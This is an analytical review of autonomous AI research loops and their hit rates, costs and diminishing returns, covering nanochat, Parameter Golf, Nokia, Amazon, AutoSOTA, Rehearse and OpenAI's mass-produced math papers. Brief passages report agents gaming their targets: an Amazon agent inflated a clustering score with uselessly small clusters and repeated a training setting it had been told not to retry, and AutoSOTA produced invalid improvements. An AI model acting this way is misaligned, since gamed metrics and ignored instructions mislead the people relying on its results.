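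Karpathy later said that a second round of the nanochat search cut the time again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. This time he told the agent to look for ideas in the code of the nanoGPT speedrun. Much of what the agent found was more tuning, but some of the helpful changes were new pieces of architecture.

### How quickly the gains run out

Ning and colleagues' 1,197 trials came from three tasks. The first was Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes, with ten minutes on eight H100s. The second was to get the highest CORE score from a 12-layer nanochat model in a fixed time. The third was to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy as fast as possible.

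Each task had a team of specialist agents. The Parameter Golf team had ten, with separate instructions to work on areas such as the architecture, the optimiser and the tokenizer. All of them read a shared record of earlier trials, including crashes. People set up the tasks and chose the specialisms, but once a search started they did not pick proposals, edit code or repair failed trials.

The hit rates were similar across the three tasks. The agents kept 36 of 900 changes in Parameter Golf (4.0%), 5 of 200 in nanochat (2.5%) and 4 of 97 in image classification (4.1%). The gains varied much more. Bits per byte in Parameter Golf fell by 0.81%, and training time for the classifier fell by 4.6%. Nanochat had the lowest hit rate but by far the largest gain, with the model's CORE score rising by 38.7%, from 0.162 to 0.224.

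That nanochat gain is too large to be noise. It is nearly four times the full spread of Karpathy's seven repeated runs, although those used a bigger model. However, much of it may depend on the particular machines used. One agent found that some attention layers were using a slow, general-purpose routine and switched them to a fast one. Later agents used the time saved to train on more text. A team whose setup already used the fast routine would gain nothing from the switch. The gain in Parameter Golf was much smaller, at 0.81%, but the agents there started from the best public entry, which left much less to fix.

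Parameter Golf is also the clearest case of diminishing returns, because Ning and colleagues report the state of the search after 200 trials as well as after 900:

| Trials | Hits | Reduction in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 | 16 (8.0%) | 0.73% |
| Next 700 | 20 (2.9%) | 0.08 points more |

The first 200 trials produced about 90% of the total gain. After that, the hit rate fell by a factor of almost three, and the average gain per trial by a factor of about 30. Each trial used at most 1.3 GPU-hours, or $4 at the price assumed earlier, so the whole search cost no more than about $3,600 in computing, with four fifths of it spent after the first 200 trials.

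Ning and colleagues ran three more searches of 200 trials from the same starting point to see which parts of their design mattered. A single general-purpose agent improved the score by 0.52% with 14 hits, and ten identical ones improved it by 0.60% with only 10 hits. Agents that couldn't see the record of earlier trials improved it by only 0.33%, with 3 hits. Seeing earlier results evidently helps, so the loop does more than sample ideas blindly. The smaller differences could be luck, since each arrangement had only one run.

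*Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) describes an open-source loop that worked on four deep-learning projects for more than a month and completed over 500 cycles. In the most successful project, the agent tried more than 200 configurations and improved the target metric by 52%. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 experiments.

The main innovation of Zhang's loop was to make the agent very cheap. Many agents make a paid call to the language model every time they check on a training run. Zhang's program instead uses ordinary system commands to check whether the run is still going, and calls the model only when it ends. He puts the model's average cost at 8 cents a day, though his breakdown by phase adds up to 16 cents. Eight hours of training on one GPU would cost $24 at $3 per GPU-hour, so even the higher figure is less than 1% of the total. The program also tries a couple of training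 steps before each real run. These trials caught faults in 18% of planned experiments, and fewer than 3% of the runs that followed crashed.

The 52% improvement is hard to interpret because Zhang does not name the project or its metric, or say how many changes were kept. The improvement is measured from the project's first baseline, which may have been weak, and comes from the best of four projects, with no figures for the other three. At the stated pace of two to four experiments per project per day, 200 experiments would take 50 to 100 days, but the paper describes a deployment of "30+ days". The loop also wasn't fully independent, since a person gave it a new directive every three to five days, usually to change direction, for example by switching to another family of models.

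### Loops on company systems

*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026), from Nokia Bell Labs, applies the same kind of loop to a messier problem. When a telecoms network develops a fault, engineers file a ticket, and the system has to find the document that explains how to resolve it. The researchers let agents change how the system represents documents, which examples it trains on, and the model itself. They scored each version by Recall@1, the share of queries for which the top result is correct.

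The best agent-built system scored 0.343, compared with 0.200 for a standard model that people had fine-tuned, 0.251 for an ensemble of such models, and 0.380 for Nokia's best internal system. The agent therefore reached 90% of the best human result after 17 experiments. Its best system trained on more pairs of related tickets and processed longer stretches of each document.

Running more experiments did not produce better systems. Min and colleagues ran eight campaigns, with these results:

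| Agents | Language model | Told of the human methods? | Experiments | Best Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Cursor Composer 2.5 | Yes | 17 | 0.343 |
| One | Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 9 | 0.338 |
| One | GPT-OSS 120B | No | 12 | 0.335 |
| One | GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 13 | 0.324 |
| One | Cursor Composer 2.5 | No | 33 | 0.274 |
| Team | Cursor Composer 2.5 | No | 132 | 0.265 |
| Team | Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 18 | 0.240 |
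| Team | GPT-OSS 120B | No | 4 | 0.204 |

The longest campaign came sixth. Every team in the table did worse than every agent working alone, although Min and colleagues conclude that using a team made no substantial difference. The teams most likely did worse because they started from a smaller model and rarely proposed replacing it. When a loop improves a model in small steps, its result depends heavily on the starting model. The top three scores are too close to rank, since the sampling error with 7,600 test queries is about half a percentage point.

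Nokia's best internal system gets its advantage from generating extra training data, combining several models and re-ranking the results. No agent tried any of these techniques, even in campaigns whose instructions described all three. The agents kept adjusting a single model instead. For instance, they extended training from one pass through the data to two without checking the training curves to see whether that made sense.

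A campaign of 10 to 20 experiments with Cursor cost $150–200 in model fees, so each experiment in the best campaign cost roughly $10, excluding computing costs. This was hundreds of times as much as in Zhang's loop. People also had to keep the loops going. Agents stopped despite instructions never to stop, repeated earlier experiments, and left much of the GPU memory unused. The researchers eventually wrote a script that restarted the agent every time it quit. The project took 10 weeks, compared with 10 months for the human-built systems, but it began with the dataset, code and evaluation produced during those 10 months.

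Amazon's deployment is the largest of these cases, and Chandran and colleagues are the most candid about waste. Over twelve weeks, they ran loops on two parts of a book recommendation system. System A places books near one another if the same customers tend to buy them. Its metric, Recall@6, is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books. Each iteration takes 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs and costs hundreds of dollars. System B sorts books into nested clusters. Each iteration takes 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU and costs around a dollar, about 760 times less than for System A.

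For System A, engineers had spent four weeks building a baseline with a Recall@6 of 3.79%. The loop went through several designs before it beat this by much:

| Design | Best Recall@6 |
|---|---|
| Agent may change only settings and architecture | 3.73% |
| Agent may rewrite the whole training script | 4.17% |
| A second agent repairs each script before it runs | 5.48% |
| A third agent suggests a new direction when progress stalls | 6.90% |

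Chandran and colleagues credit the added agents with the later gains, and there is some direct evidence for this. On its first use, the repairing agent fixed 14 bugs in one script, including one that would have run an eight-GPU job on a single GPU for over ten hours. But each design also started with the findings from all earlier designs, so it is unclear how far the first agent would have got with the same total number of iterations. The final figure also comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates. Using the average over all 11, which was 6.18%, lowers the improvement over the engineers' baseline from 82% to 63%, which is still large.

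System A also produced the best example in these logs of an agent going beyond tuning. The baseline covered only the 17% of books whose purchase history linked them to others. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed the gap and, without being asked, added a way to place the remaining books using their descriptions. Coverage rose almost sixfold in one iteration. The agent could see the problem only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

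System B, the cheaper loop, wasted more of its runs, with about 65% of its roughly 150 iterations productive. In one run, 11 iterations in a row failed because the evaluation program hit its ten-minute limit, and the failures stopped only when a person stepped in. The agent also tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although it had been instructed not to try this again because it caused overfitting. Such mistakes hardly matter at a dollar each, but eleven failures in a row on System A would have cost thousands of dollars and taken about a week. The Amazon team therefore checks code in advance on System A and simply undoes failures on System B.

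Both systems stalled until the agent received new direction from outside its own search. On System A, the third agent advised the first to stop adjusting the model and build better inputs from the purchase data, and Recall@6 rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three iterations. On System B, the agent raised the main score from 0.348 to 0.691 by itself in the first phase. Three later phases, each with a new direction from a person, raised it only to 0.735. Karpathy's second round also drew on the speedrun, and Prime Intellect found in a search of about 10,000 runs that its agents needed new human records to keep improving.

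Changing direction can't help if the metric is wrong, and System B's agent never questioned its metric. It raised the similarity score by splitting books into clusters too small to be useful, so the engineers limited the number of levels and added measures of genre purity and cluster size. None of the 15 runs met all three targets at once. A person eventually concluded that the targets conflicted and fixed the problem outside the model. The agent wasn't allowed to change the evaluation, but it could have reported that the targets looked incompatible. Neither system's metric had yet been tested against customer behavior.

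Chandran and colleagues estimate that the loops saved about eight engineer-weeks. This figure deserves little weight because it includes time for failed iterations and repeated tests of known failures, which a competent engineer might never have run. They also assume that a person would have needed all 220 experiments to learn the same things. In their estimate, they do not mention the time people spent building three agents, rewriting instructions between runs and checking results.

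### The logs side by side

The table gathers the figures. A dash means that the account gives none.

| Task | Runs | Hits | Cost per run | Total gain | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's public program, one GPU | 83 | 15 (18%) | 5 minutes on 1 GPU | 2.8% lower bits per byte after a follow-up session | None during the search |
| Same program, consumer GPU | 33 | 7 (21%) | 5 minutes on 1 GPU | 3.5% lower bits per byte | – |
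| Full nanochat, eight H100s | 276 | 29 (11%) | – | – | None during the search |
| Full nanochat, 12 layers | About 700 | About 20 (3%) | – | 11% less time to train a 24-layer model | None during the search; a person tested the result |
| Parameter Golf, specialist agents | 900 | 36 (4.0%) | Up to 1.3 GPU-hours | 0.81% lower bits per byte | None during the search |
| Nanochat, specialist agents | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | – | 38.7% higher CORE score | None during the search |
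| Image classifier, specialist agents | 97 | 4 (4.1%) | Ten trainings of about 26 seconds | 4.6% less training time | None during the search |
| Deep Researcher Agent, best project | 200+ | – | A few cents for the agent, plus hours of training | 52% over first baseline | A directive every 3–5 days |
| Nokia ticket retrieval, best of 8 campaigns | 17 | – | About $10 for the agent, plus up to 10 GPU-hours | Recall@1 of 0.343, against 0.380 for the best human system | Restarts and supervision |
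| Amazon System A | 60+ | – | Hundreds of dollars | Recall@6 from 3.79% to 6.18% (average) | Engineers redesigned the loop |
| Amazon System B | 150+ | – | About $1 | Coherence score from 0.348 to 0.735 | New directions and instructions between runs |

The gains can't be ranked, because they are in different units and start from baselines of very different quality. The hit rates are a little more comparable. Meta's is the highest at 29.6%, though a good deal of that may be due to noise. The two short searches on code that nobody had tuned for the hardware and time limit had rates of around 20%, and the 276-experiment run on the full nanochat code had a rate of 11%. The other known rates are between 2.5% and 4.1%.

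The main weakness of these case reports is that none has a control group. They show that a model improved while an agent was working on it, but not how much it would have improved if an engineer or a simple tuning program had used the same amount of computing power. Ning and colleagues' extra runs only compare one arrangement of agents with another. For Nokia and Amazon, even the comparison with humans is unclear, because people built the starting point and kept intervening. METR accordingly classes the autoresearch result as an anecdote, separate from benchmarks and from measurements of how much agents speed up researchers.

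The other weakness is selection, because people whose loops find nothing have little reason to write about it, while striking successes spread quickly. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, let an agent run 37 experiments in eight hours, and adlrocha reports that the resulting model scored 19% higher than one twice its size. Willison (2026) describes how Lütke then used a similar loop on Liquid, Shopify's software for building web pages, and made it 53% faster. Both results may be sound, but we cannot count other people's failed attempts.

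Nokia's study lists all eight of its campaigns, which gives an idea of how much selective reporting can matter. The best campaign reached 90% of the top human score, but the average was 0.291, or 76%, and two campaigns did worse than the older human-built ensemble. Readers would have had no reason to suspect this if Min and colleagues had published only their best campaign.

The accounts of failure are probably more reliable than the accounts of success, since authors gain little by exaggerating how often their agents crashed or repeated themselves. They may be going out of date, though, because Amazon's loops ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models. Better models might waste fewer runs without proposing better ideas, and one can't tell these improvements apart from the log of a single loop. Doing so requires an experiment that gives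 the agent and a simpler search method the same code, the same settings to change and the same number of runs.

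## Agents against random search, and the choice of which experiments to run

Karpathy disagreed with critics who called his loop a rediscovery of AutoML. Kahn quotes him calling neural architecture search, one branch of AutoML, "totally useless by comparison". Karpathy said his loop uses a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet.

This reply is about architecture search, but hyperparameter tuners are the more important comparison for agents. Most of the successful changes in Karpathy's own log were new values for existing settings, which is what those tuners search for.

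### Agents and tuners on the same task

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on Karpathy's five-minute task. Each method got 24 hours of training time, enough for about 300 runs in most cases, and they repeated every search three times. The tuners could change 14 settings, which a program extracted from Karpathy's script, within ranges chosen by people.

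Random search picks settings at random, without using earlier results. TPE (the tree-structured Parzen estimator) sorts past runs into good and bad ones and proposes settings that resemble the good ones. CMA-ES draws settings from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that gave the best results. Ferreira and colleagues invented Centaur, which uses CMA-ES but lets a language model replace its proposal on 30% of runs.

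The starting script scored about 0.991 bits per byte. These are the main results:

| Method | What it could change | Best bits per byte (average of 3 searches) | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | Whole script | 0.9814 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
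| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole script | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |

The better code-editing agent achieved about four times the improvement of random search and tied with TPE. Ferreira and colleagues say the agent fell short of TPE, but the difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the variation between repeated searches. The agent that could change only the 14 settings did worse than random search because it took tiny steps and stayed close to its starting point.

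On this task the critics were largely right. A free program with no built-in knowledge of language models did as well as an agent running on one of the best models of early 2026, even though the comparison left out the time the agent spent thinking. The tuners did have some human help, because Karpathy had already gathered the important settings at the top of his script and someone had to pick sensible ranges. The agents had no tools, including the internet access that Karpathy mentioned. Replacing Qwen with Opus raised the code-editing agent's improvement by almost half, so one of the stronger models released since then might well beat TPE.

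Centaur's result suggests combining CMA-ES with a language model, but it's less clear what the model contributes. In one Centaur search, the model made 88 of the 275 proposals and found 6 of the 24 improvements, a hit rate of 7%, compared with 10% for CMA-ES's own proposals. The model's proposals may still have helped by moving CMA-ES's search into a better region. Some used knowledge that CMA-ES can't get from scores, such as rounding a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware. But Centaur also slightly beat TPE with a model of only 0.8 billion parameters, and none of the nine methods replaces the language model with random changes, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from knowledge. Giving the model more control made the results worse. When Qwen3.5-27B made 80% of the proposals, Centaur scored 0.9902, worse than random search.

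### Ten thousand experiments on one problem

Li argues that agents do more than tune. Over 27 days, two agents running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. For each experiment, an agent filled in a form, choosing one of six pretrained image or video models (the backbone), one of five ways to combine frames over time, one of four ways to pool the result and one of three training objectives. It also set several continuous values and four more training settings, which had 300 possible combinations. Without the continuous values, there were 108,000 possible combinations in total, and the agents tried 2.4% of them. An average experiment used about 0.3 GPU-hours, which cost roughly $1.

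The metric is average precision, for which 1 is perfect. Li compares the agents with three baselines:

| Search | Best score after 50 runs | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Random search from scratch | 0.965 | 0.975 | – |
| Agents' own runs in random order | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| TPE choosing among the agents' runs | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

The simple methods in the last two rows could pick only from experiments that the agents had designed. Shuffling the runs also brings some of the agents' good late ideas to the front. So although these methods appear to beat the agents, neither row measures how random search or TPE would do alone.

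The fair comparison is with the 172 configurations that Li drew at random and trained from scratch. The agents lead by 0.020 after 50 runs and by 0.010 after 100. However, Li starts counting the agents' runs after the last of four bug fixes. By then they had run more than 7,000 experiments and settled on the winning backbone, V-JEPA 2, which random search had to find again. Some of the lead must come from this large head start. Li also did not run a TPE search from scratch, which Ferreira and colleagues' results suggest would have been much stronger than random search.

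Fixing the bugs accounts for most of the improvement over the whole campaign. The evaluation used the wrong data split, the training program ignored the chosen objective and pooling method, and the final evaluation ran the model differently from training. As people fixed these faults over three days, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925. These scores aren't comparable with the higher ones in the table. Until the training program was fixed, the agents were comparing training objectives that had no effect, so any differences between them were noise. The agents were good at repairing crashes, with 52 of 64 repairs working the first time, but they missed faults that produced a plausible score.

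Li's main evidence that the agents did "genuine architecture search" is that the choice of backbone and frame-combining method explains 94% of the variation in scores after the fixes. This shows that architecture matters a great deal on this task, but not that the agents chose it well. Li also found that architecture explained 75% of the variation on a second set of collision videos, where all 31 experiments were random.

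### Searching beyond a list of settings

An agent that edits code can make improvements that no tuner could, because a tuner only changes the settings it is given. The clearest example is from *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a system that takes a published machine-learning paper, gets its code running and tries to beat its main result. While working on a program that speeds up text generation, its agents noticed that the program was rejecting an unusual number of draft words and traced this to a line that reused a variable by mistake. Removing the line produced most of a 13% gain in speed.

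AutoSOTA beat the published method on 105 of 125 papers, taking about five hours each. On the other 20, it produced invalid improvements that a supervising agent failed to prevent. The sample was favourable because Li, Shao and colleagues had tried 745 papers and dropped those whose code wouldn't install or took more than four GPU-hours to run. The gains appear fat-tailed, with an average of 7.5% over the 105 papers and a median of 2.7%. Eleven papers with gains above 20% account for almost half of the total gain.

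Of the 125 attempts, 64 ended with a change to the algorithm, with an average gain of 8.8%, and 41 ended with tuned settings, with an average gain of 5.7%. The agents didn't choose this mix freely, because the system forces an agent to try a structural change after three tuning experiments in a row. It then allows up to five more experiments to make the change work before going back, which partly overcomes the weakness of a hill-climber. The distinction between algorithms and settings is also not always clear. One of the algorithmic improvements replaced a single step of a calculation with six, each with its own tuned constant. Its reported gain is on the same score that the agent used to tune those constants.

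Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, give a more direct measure of how far new algorithms beat tuning. A language model wrote research ideas in plain English, a program turned each into code and ran it, and the model saw the results before writing the next batch. In each batch after the first, some ideas were variants of earlier successes and the rest had to be new, with the share of variants growing over time. Si and colleagues ran this search with three models on two tasks:

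| Task | Starting code | Best idea found | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time in a version of the nanoGPT speedrun | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Accuracy on maths problems after further training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

Each model produced 800 ideas for the speedrun task and 500 for the maths task. The human results aren't equally hard to beat. The 2.1 minutes for the speedrun is the record of December 2025, which many people had contributed to, while the 68.8% for maths is the best result by a student in a Stanford course. The search's lead of 0.6 points over that student could easily be luck, since both scores are the highest of many on the same validation questions.

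A model classified each idea as algorithmic or as tuning, meaning that it could be carried out by changing existing settings. Most ideas were algorithmic, including 91% of Claude Opus 4.5's on the speedrun task. Its best algorithmic idea there lowered the validation loss (the model's prediction error) from 3.255 to 3.141, and the best of its 70 or so tuning ideas reached 3.147, about 95% of the same improvement. On the maths task, the best result, 69.4%, came from a tuning idea by Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose best algorithmic idea reached 67.4%. If the classification is right, a good tuner might have found most of the gain on both tasks, though Si and colleagues didn't run one.

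They did test whether the agent learns from its results. They compared the first 240 ideas from a GPT-5 search on the speedrun task with 240 ideas that GPT-5 wrote without seeing any results. Both sets did about equally well in the first batch, when neither had any feedback, and the search was clearly ahead from the second batch on. This agrees with Ning and colleagues' finding that agents do worse when they can't see earlier trials.

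*Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation with a chapter on the same work, concludes that AI can search a larger space of learning algorithms than people can explore by hand. The number of ideas supports that claim but doesn't show that a broader search finds better algorithms. On the speedrun task, the best human code was still more than nine times faster.

### How quickly returns fall within a search

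Of the three models, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached its best result, 69.4%, in the third of ten batches, and none of its remaining 350 ideas beat it.

For the collision experiments, Li fits the best score after *N* runs with the formula *a* − *bN*^(−*c*), where *a* is the highest score the search could ever reach and *bN*^(−*c*) is the remaining gap. For the 3,003 runs after the bug fixes, *c* is 0.11. Ten times as many runs would multiply the gap by 10^(−0.11), or about 0.78, closing about 22% of it. Closing half would take about 550 times as many runs, or over 1.6 million experiments, at a cost of around $1.5 million.

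The exponent is only a rough summary of the agents' progress. Between runs 50 and 500, their best score closed more than half of the gap to Li's estimated ceiling of 0.994, much faster than the curve predicts. The fit evidently reflects the long, flat stretch that followed. Agents can also search well despite a low exponent. For random search from scratch, Li estimates an exponent of 0.77, which means ten times as many runs would close 83% of the gap to the ceiling. But that ceiling is only 0.976, which the agents had already passed.

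Ji and Ding measured the decline in a more useful way, using the public logs of AutoSOTA. They compared the first two experiments on each paper with the sixth and later ones:

| | Experiments 1–2 | Experiment 6 onwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of changes that helped | 70% | 43% | 39% |
| Average gain of a helpful change | 3.6% | 0.3% | 92% |
| Yield per run | 2.5% | 0.13% | 95% |

The third row is the product of the first two. Yield per run fell about 20-fold, while the hit rate fell by less than half. The pattern was similar in Parameter Golf, where yield fell roughly 30-fold.

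The real fall could be smaller or larger than the logs show. AutoSOTA stops early once it passes a target, so the late experiments come disproportionately from papers that were hard to improve, which exaggerates the fall. But Ji and Ding count any improvement as a success, however small. Many of the late gains of around 0.3% may be noise, in which case the real yield fell further.

When yield falls this much, one option is to move to another problem, and another is to choose more carefully which ideas to run.

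### Choosing experiments before running them

Pre-run selection means having a model compare proposals and running only the most promising. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* They took 895 programs that agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks and formed 18,438 pairs. Given the code of both programs and a written description of the data, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better one 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It picked the best of five programs 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

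Even when the programs were run, the one with the better validation score was also better on the final test data only 72.2% of the time. Reading the code for a few seconds therefore gave about half the advantage over guessing that hours of computing gave. Zheng and colleagues then used this method in an agent that writes ten candidate programs and runs one. Across five scientific tasks, it reached its best result about six times as fast as AIDE, the tree-search agent on which they based it.

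Zheng and colleagues' judge compared finished programs, whereas Ji and Ding's system, Rehearse, compares proposed edits. Ji and Ding also measured how its judgement changes during a search. At each step the agent proposes five changes to different parts of the training process and explains why each should work. A judge, which is another call to the same model, compares every pair twice, swapping their order the second time because models tend to favour whichever option comes first. A proposal earns a vote only if it wins both times. Rehearse then runs the proposal with the most votes.

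To test the judge separately, Ji and Ding built 366 pairs of changes from the AutoSOTA logs. In 296 of them, both changes started from the same version of the code, and one had helped while the other hadn't. The judge saw what each change was and why it might work, but not the result. On these 296 pairs, it was right 79.5% of the time when it gave a verdict. That is much higher than Zheng and colleagues' 61.5%, but the task was easier, since the judge could abstain and usually only had to tell a success from a failure.

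Over all 366 pairs, the judge's accuracy was 82.8% early in a search but fell to 56.9%, close to guessing, once the loop had accepted three or more changes. The judge also gave verdicts on more of the pairs, 85% instead of 76%. Ji and Ding call this a confidence cliff. A plausible reason is that each accepted change alters the code, so general knowledge about what usually works becomes a poorer guide to what will work next. Late pairs may also be harder to judge.

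Showing the judge what the loop had already tried restored most of its accuracy, and the form of the record mattered. These are the results on the late pairs:

| Record shown to the judge | Pairs with a verdict | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 56.9% |
| Everything tried so far | 80% | 70.8% |
| The agent's own reflections | 90% | 74.1% |
| A summary written by a model | 78% | 80.9% |
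| Similar attempts only | 77% | 83.5% |

The last row is the version Rehearse uses. For each proposal, it retrieves past attempts with similar descriptions and shows only each change and whether it worked. Adding the logged reasons for failures lowered accuracy to 80.6%, perhaps because those reasons are often wrong.

There are probably few late pairs. Ji and Ding tried a simple rule that picks whichever proposal is less like past failures, and it produced a choice for 145 pairs overall but only 23 late ones. The difference between a summary and similar attempts could therefore be chance, but the gap between some record and none is too large to dismiss. The rule did no better than guessing, because a good idea often looks like a failed one. In one search, lowering a setting called weight decay from 0.2 to 0.15 failed, but raising it to 0.25, then 0.30, then 0.35 helped each time.

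Ji and Ding then spent 4,000 training runs on live searches of 100 runs each, repeating every search five times. On nanochat, they tested the parts of the system separately:

| How the loop chose each run | Average improvement after 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Propose one change and run it | 7.1% |
| Propose five and run the first | 6.9% |
| Propose five and run the judge's choice | 8.4% |
| The same, with a record of similar attempts | 10.7% |

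Having more ideas did not help without a judge to choose among them. With a judge, the loop improved by 1.3 points over the plain version, and adding the record gained another 2.3 points. Rehearse also beat the plain loop on two other tasks. It raised image-classification accuracy by 2.85%, compared with 2.10% for the plain loop, and cut a forecasting model's error by 54%, compared with 40%. It finished ahead in nine of the ten paired searches on those tasks.

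On nanochat, however, most of the advantage came early. After 30 runs Rehearse led by 8.9% to 3.3%, largely because it found a helpful cut in batch size sooner. The plain loop gained more over the remaining 70 runs, 3.8 points against 1.8, so Rehearse's advantage came partly from reaching the same easy improvement faster. The other two tasks fit the idea of a late cliff better, since the two loops stayed close for the first 50 runs and separated afterwards.

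The comparison gives both loops the same number of training runs and leaves out the cost of proposing and judging. Rehearse makes 20 judging calls before every run, or 2,000 in a search. On image classification, it needed 54 runs to match what the plain loop reached in 100. It therefore saves money only if judging adds less than about 85% to the cost of a run (the 46 runs saved, divided by the 54 made). A 30-minute run, as used here, costs $1.50 on one GPU at $3 an hour, so each judging call would have to cost less than about 6 cents. With Karpathy's five-minute runs, the limit would be about 1 cent. For runs of 1,000 GPU-hours, judging would add almost nothing to the cost, but nobody has tested Rehearse on runs that long.

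### Training a model to have better ideas

Another approach is to train the model to produce better ideas instead of filtering them. Si and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They used a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on the same two tasks. At each training step, it wrote 256 ideas for the maths task or 128 for the speedrun task. Each idea's score was the result it achieved when run, or zero if its code failed.

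The average idea improved. On the maths task, average accuracy, counting failures as zero, rose from 25% to 34% over 40 steps. However, the best idea at each step did not improve, and a search's result depends on its best idea because the loop can discard the rest.

The zeros explain much of this. Complicated ideas fail more often because the program that writes the code gets them wrong, so the easiest way to raise the average is to propose simple changes that nearly always run. The model did this, and its reasoning before each idea became much shorter and its ideas nearly identical. On the speedrun task, two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 after 68 steps. One replaced the network's normalisation method, and the other averaged saved copies of the network. The best score among many ideas depends on how widely the scores vary as well as on their average,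 and the training had removed most of the variety in the ideas.

The reinforcement learning run also used a lot of compute, with 68 steps of 128 ideas each coming to about 8,700 experiments and up to 29,000 GPU-hours. The evolutionary search with Claude Opus 4.5 used 800 experiments and at most 2,700 GPU-hours on the same task, and its results did improve. Si and colleagues briefly tried rewarding longer reasoning, penalising similar ideas and showing the model its earlier attempts, but stopped when they saw no clear gain in the first few steps. An obvious alternative would be to reward the best idea in each batch instead of the average, so that risky ideas aren't penalised when they fail.

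## Success rates in mathematics, algorithm search and laboratory science

Outside model training, the largest published count of attempts comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. TechSpot reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The success rate, counting partial progress, was therefore about 9%. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

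A research loop keeps working on the same script, but each of these attempts was on a new problem, so their success rate doesn't have to fall as the search goes on. A proof's correctness also doesn't depend on a random seed, so nobody has to run it again to rule out luck.

### What the October release cost

According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Counting only the full solutions, about 234, lowers the success rate from 9% to 6%.

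OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. That covers only the attempts that worked. If each failed attempt cost about as much, the search cost $1,100 to $11,000 per result, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. This is still cheap for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve, though there were some expensive exceptions. The most famous result in the release, on the Riemann hypothesis, didn't come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computing.

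Reading a proof can now cost more than finding it. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for a person's time, a 40-hour reading costs $4,000. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, removes most of that work. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete certificate at 42%. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Xena sets out tests for AI-written Lean code, but by mid-November nobody had run them systematically on the whole release.

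The Riemann result shows how much less people may need to read when a proof is checked in Lean. The Riemann zeta function is closely tied to the spacing of the prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all its important zeros lie on a single line. OpenAI's model proved that none lie beyond a certain distance from that line, which nobody had managed for any fixed distance. The paper has 199 pages, but the formal statement has only nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read those nine lines. Understanding why it's true takes much longer. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes this proof as one that human experts have worked through, unlike other recent AI proofs.

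OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had Lean code. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

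The sign error also shows a risk in letting results build on each other. Theorems combine better than training tricks do, because using one doesn't reduce the benefit of another. Four other papers in the release cite the Riemann result. The model's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two more of the new papers. A mistake in any of these papers would carry over to every result that depends on it, much as a lucky score in a research loop becomes the baseline for later experiments.

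### Whether AI solves only the easier problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, some famous and many that hardly anyone had tried to solve. In early 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people had solved about fifty of them with AI assistance and that about six hundred remained unsolved. He thought AI was good at "systematically exploring this long tail and knocking off the easiest of the problems", and he expected each big advance in the models to make a few more solvable.

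Fifty out of 650 is about 8%, close to the rate for OpenAI's release, but the two rates aren't comparable. The fifty came from many people using many models, often several times on the same problem, and nobody recorded all the failures.

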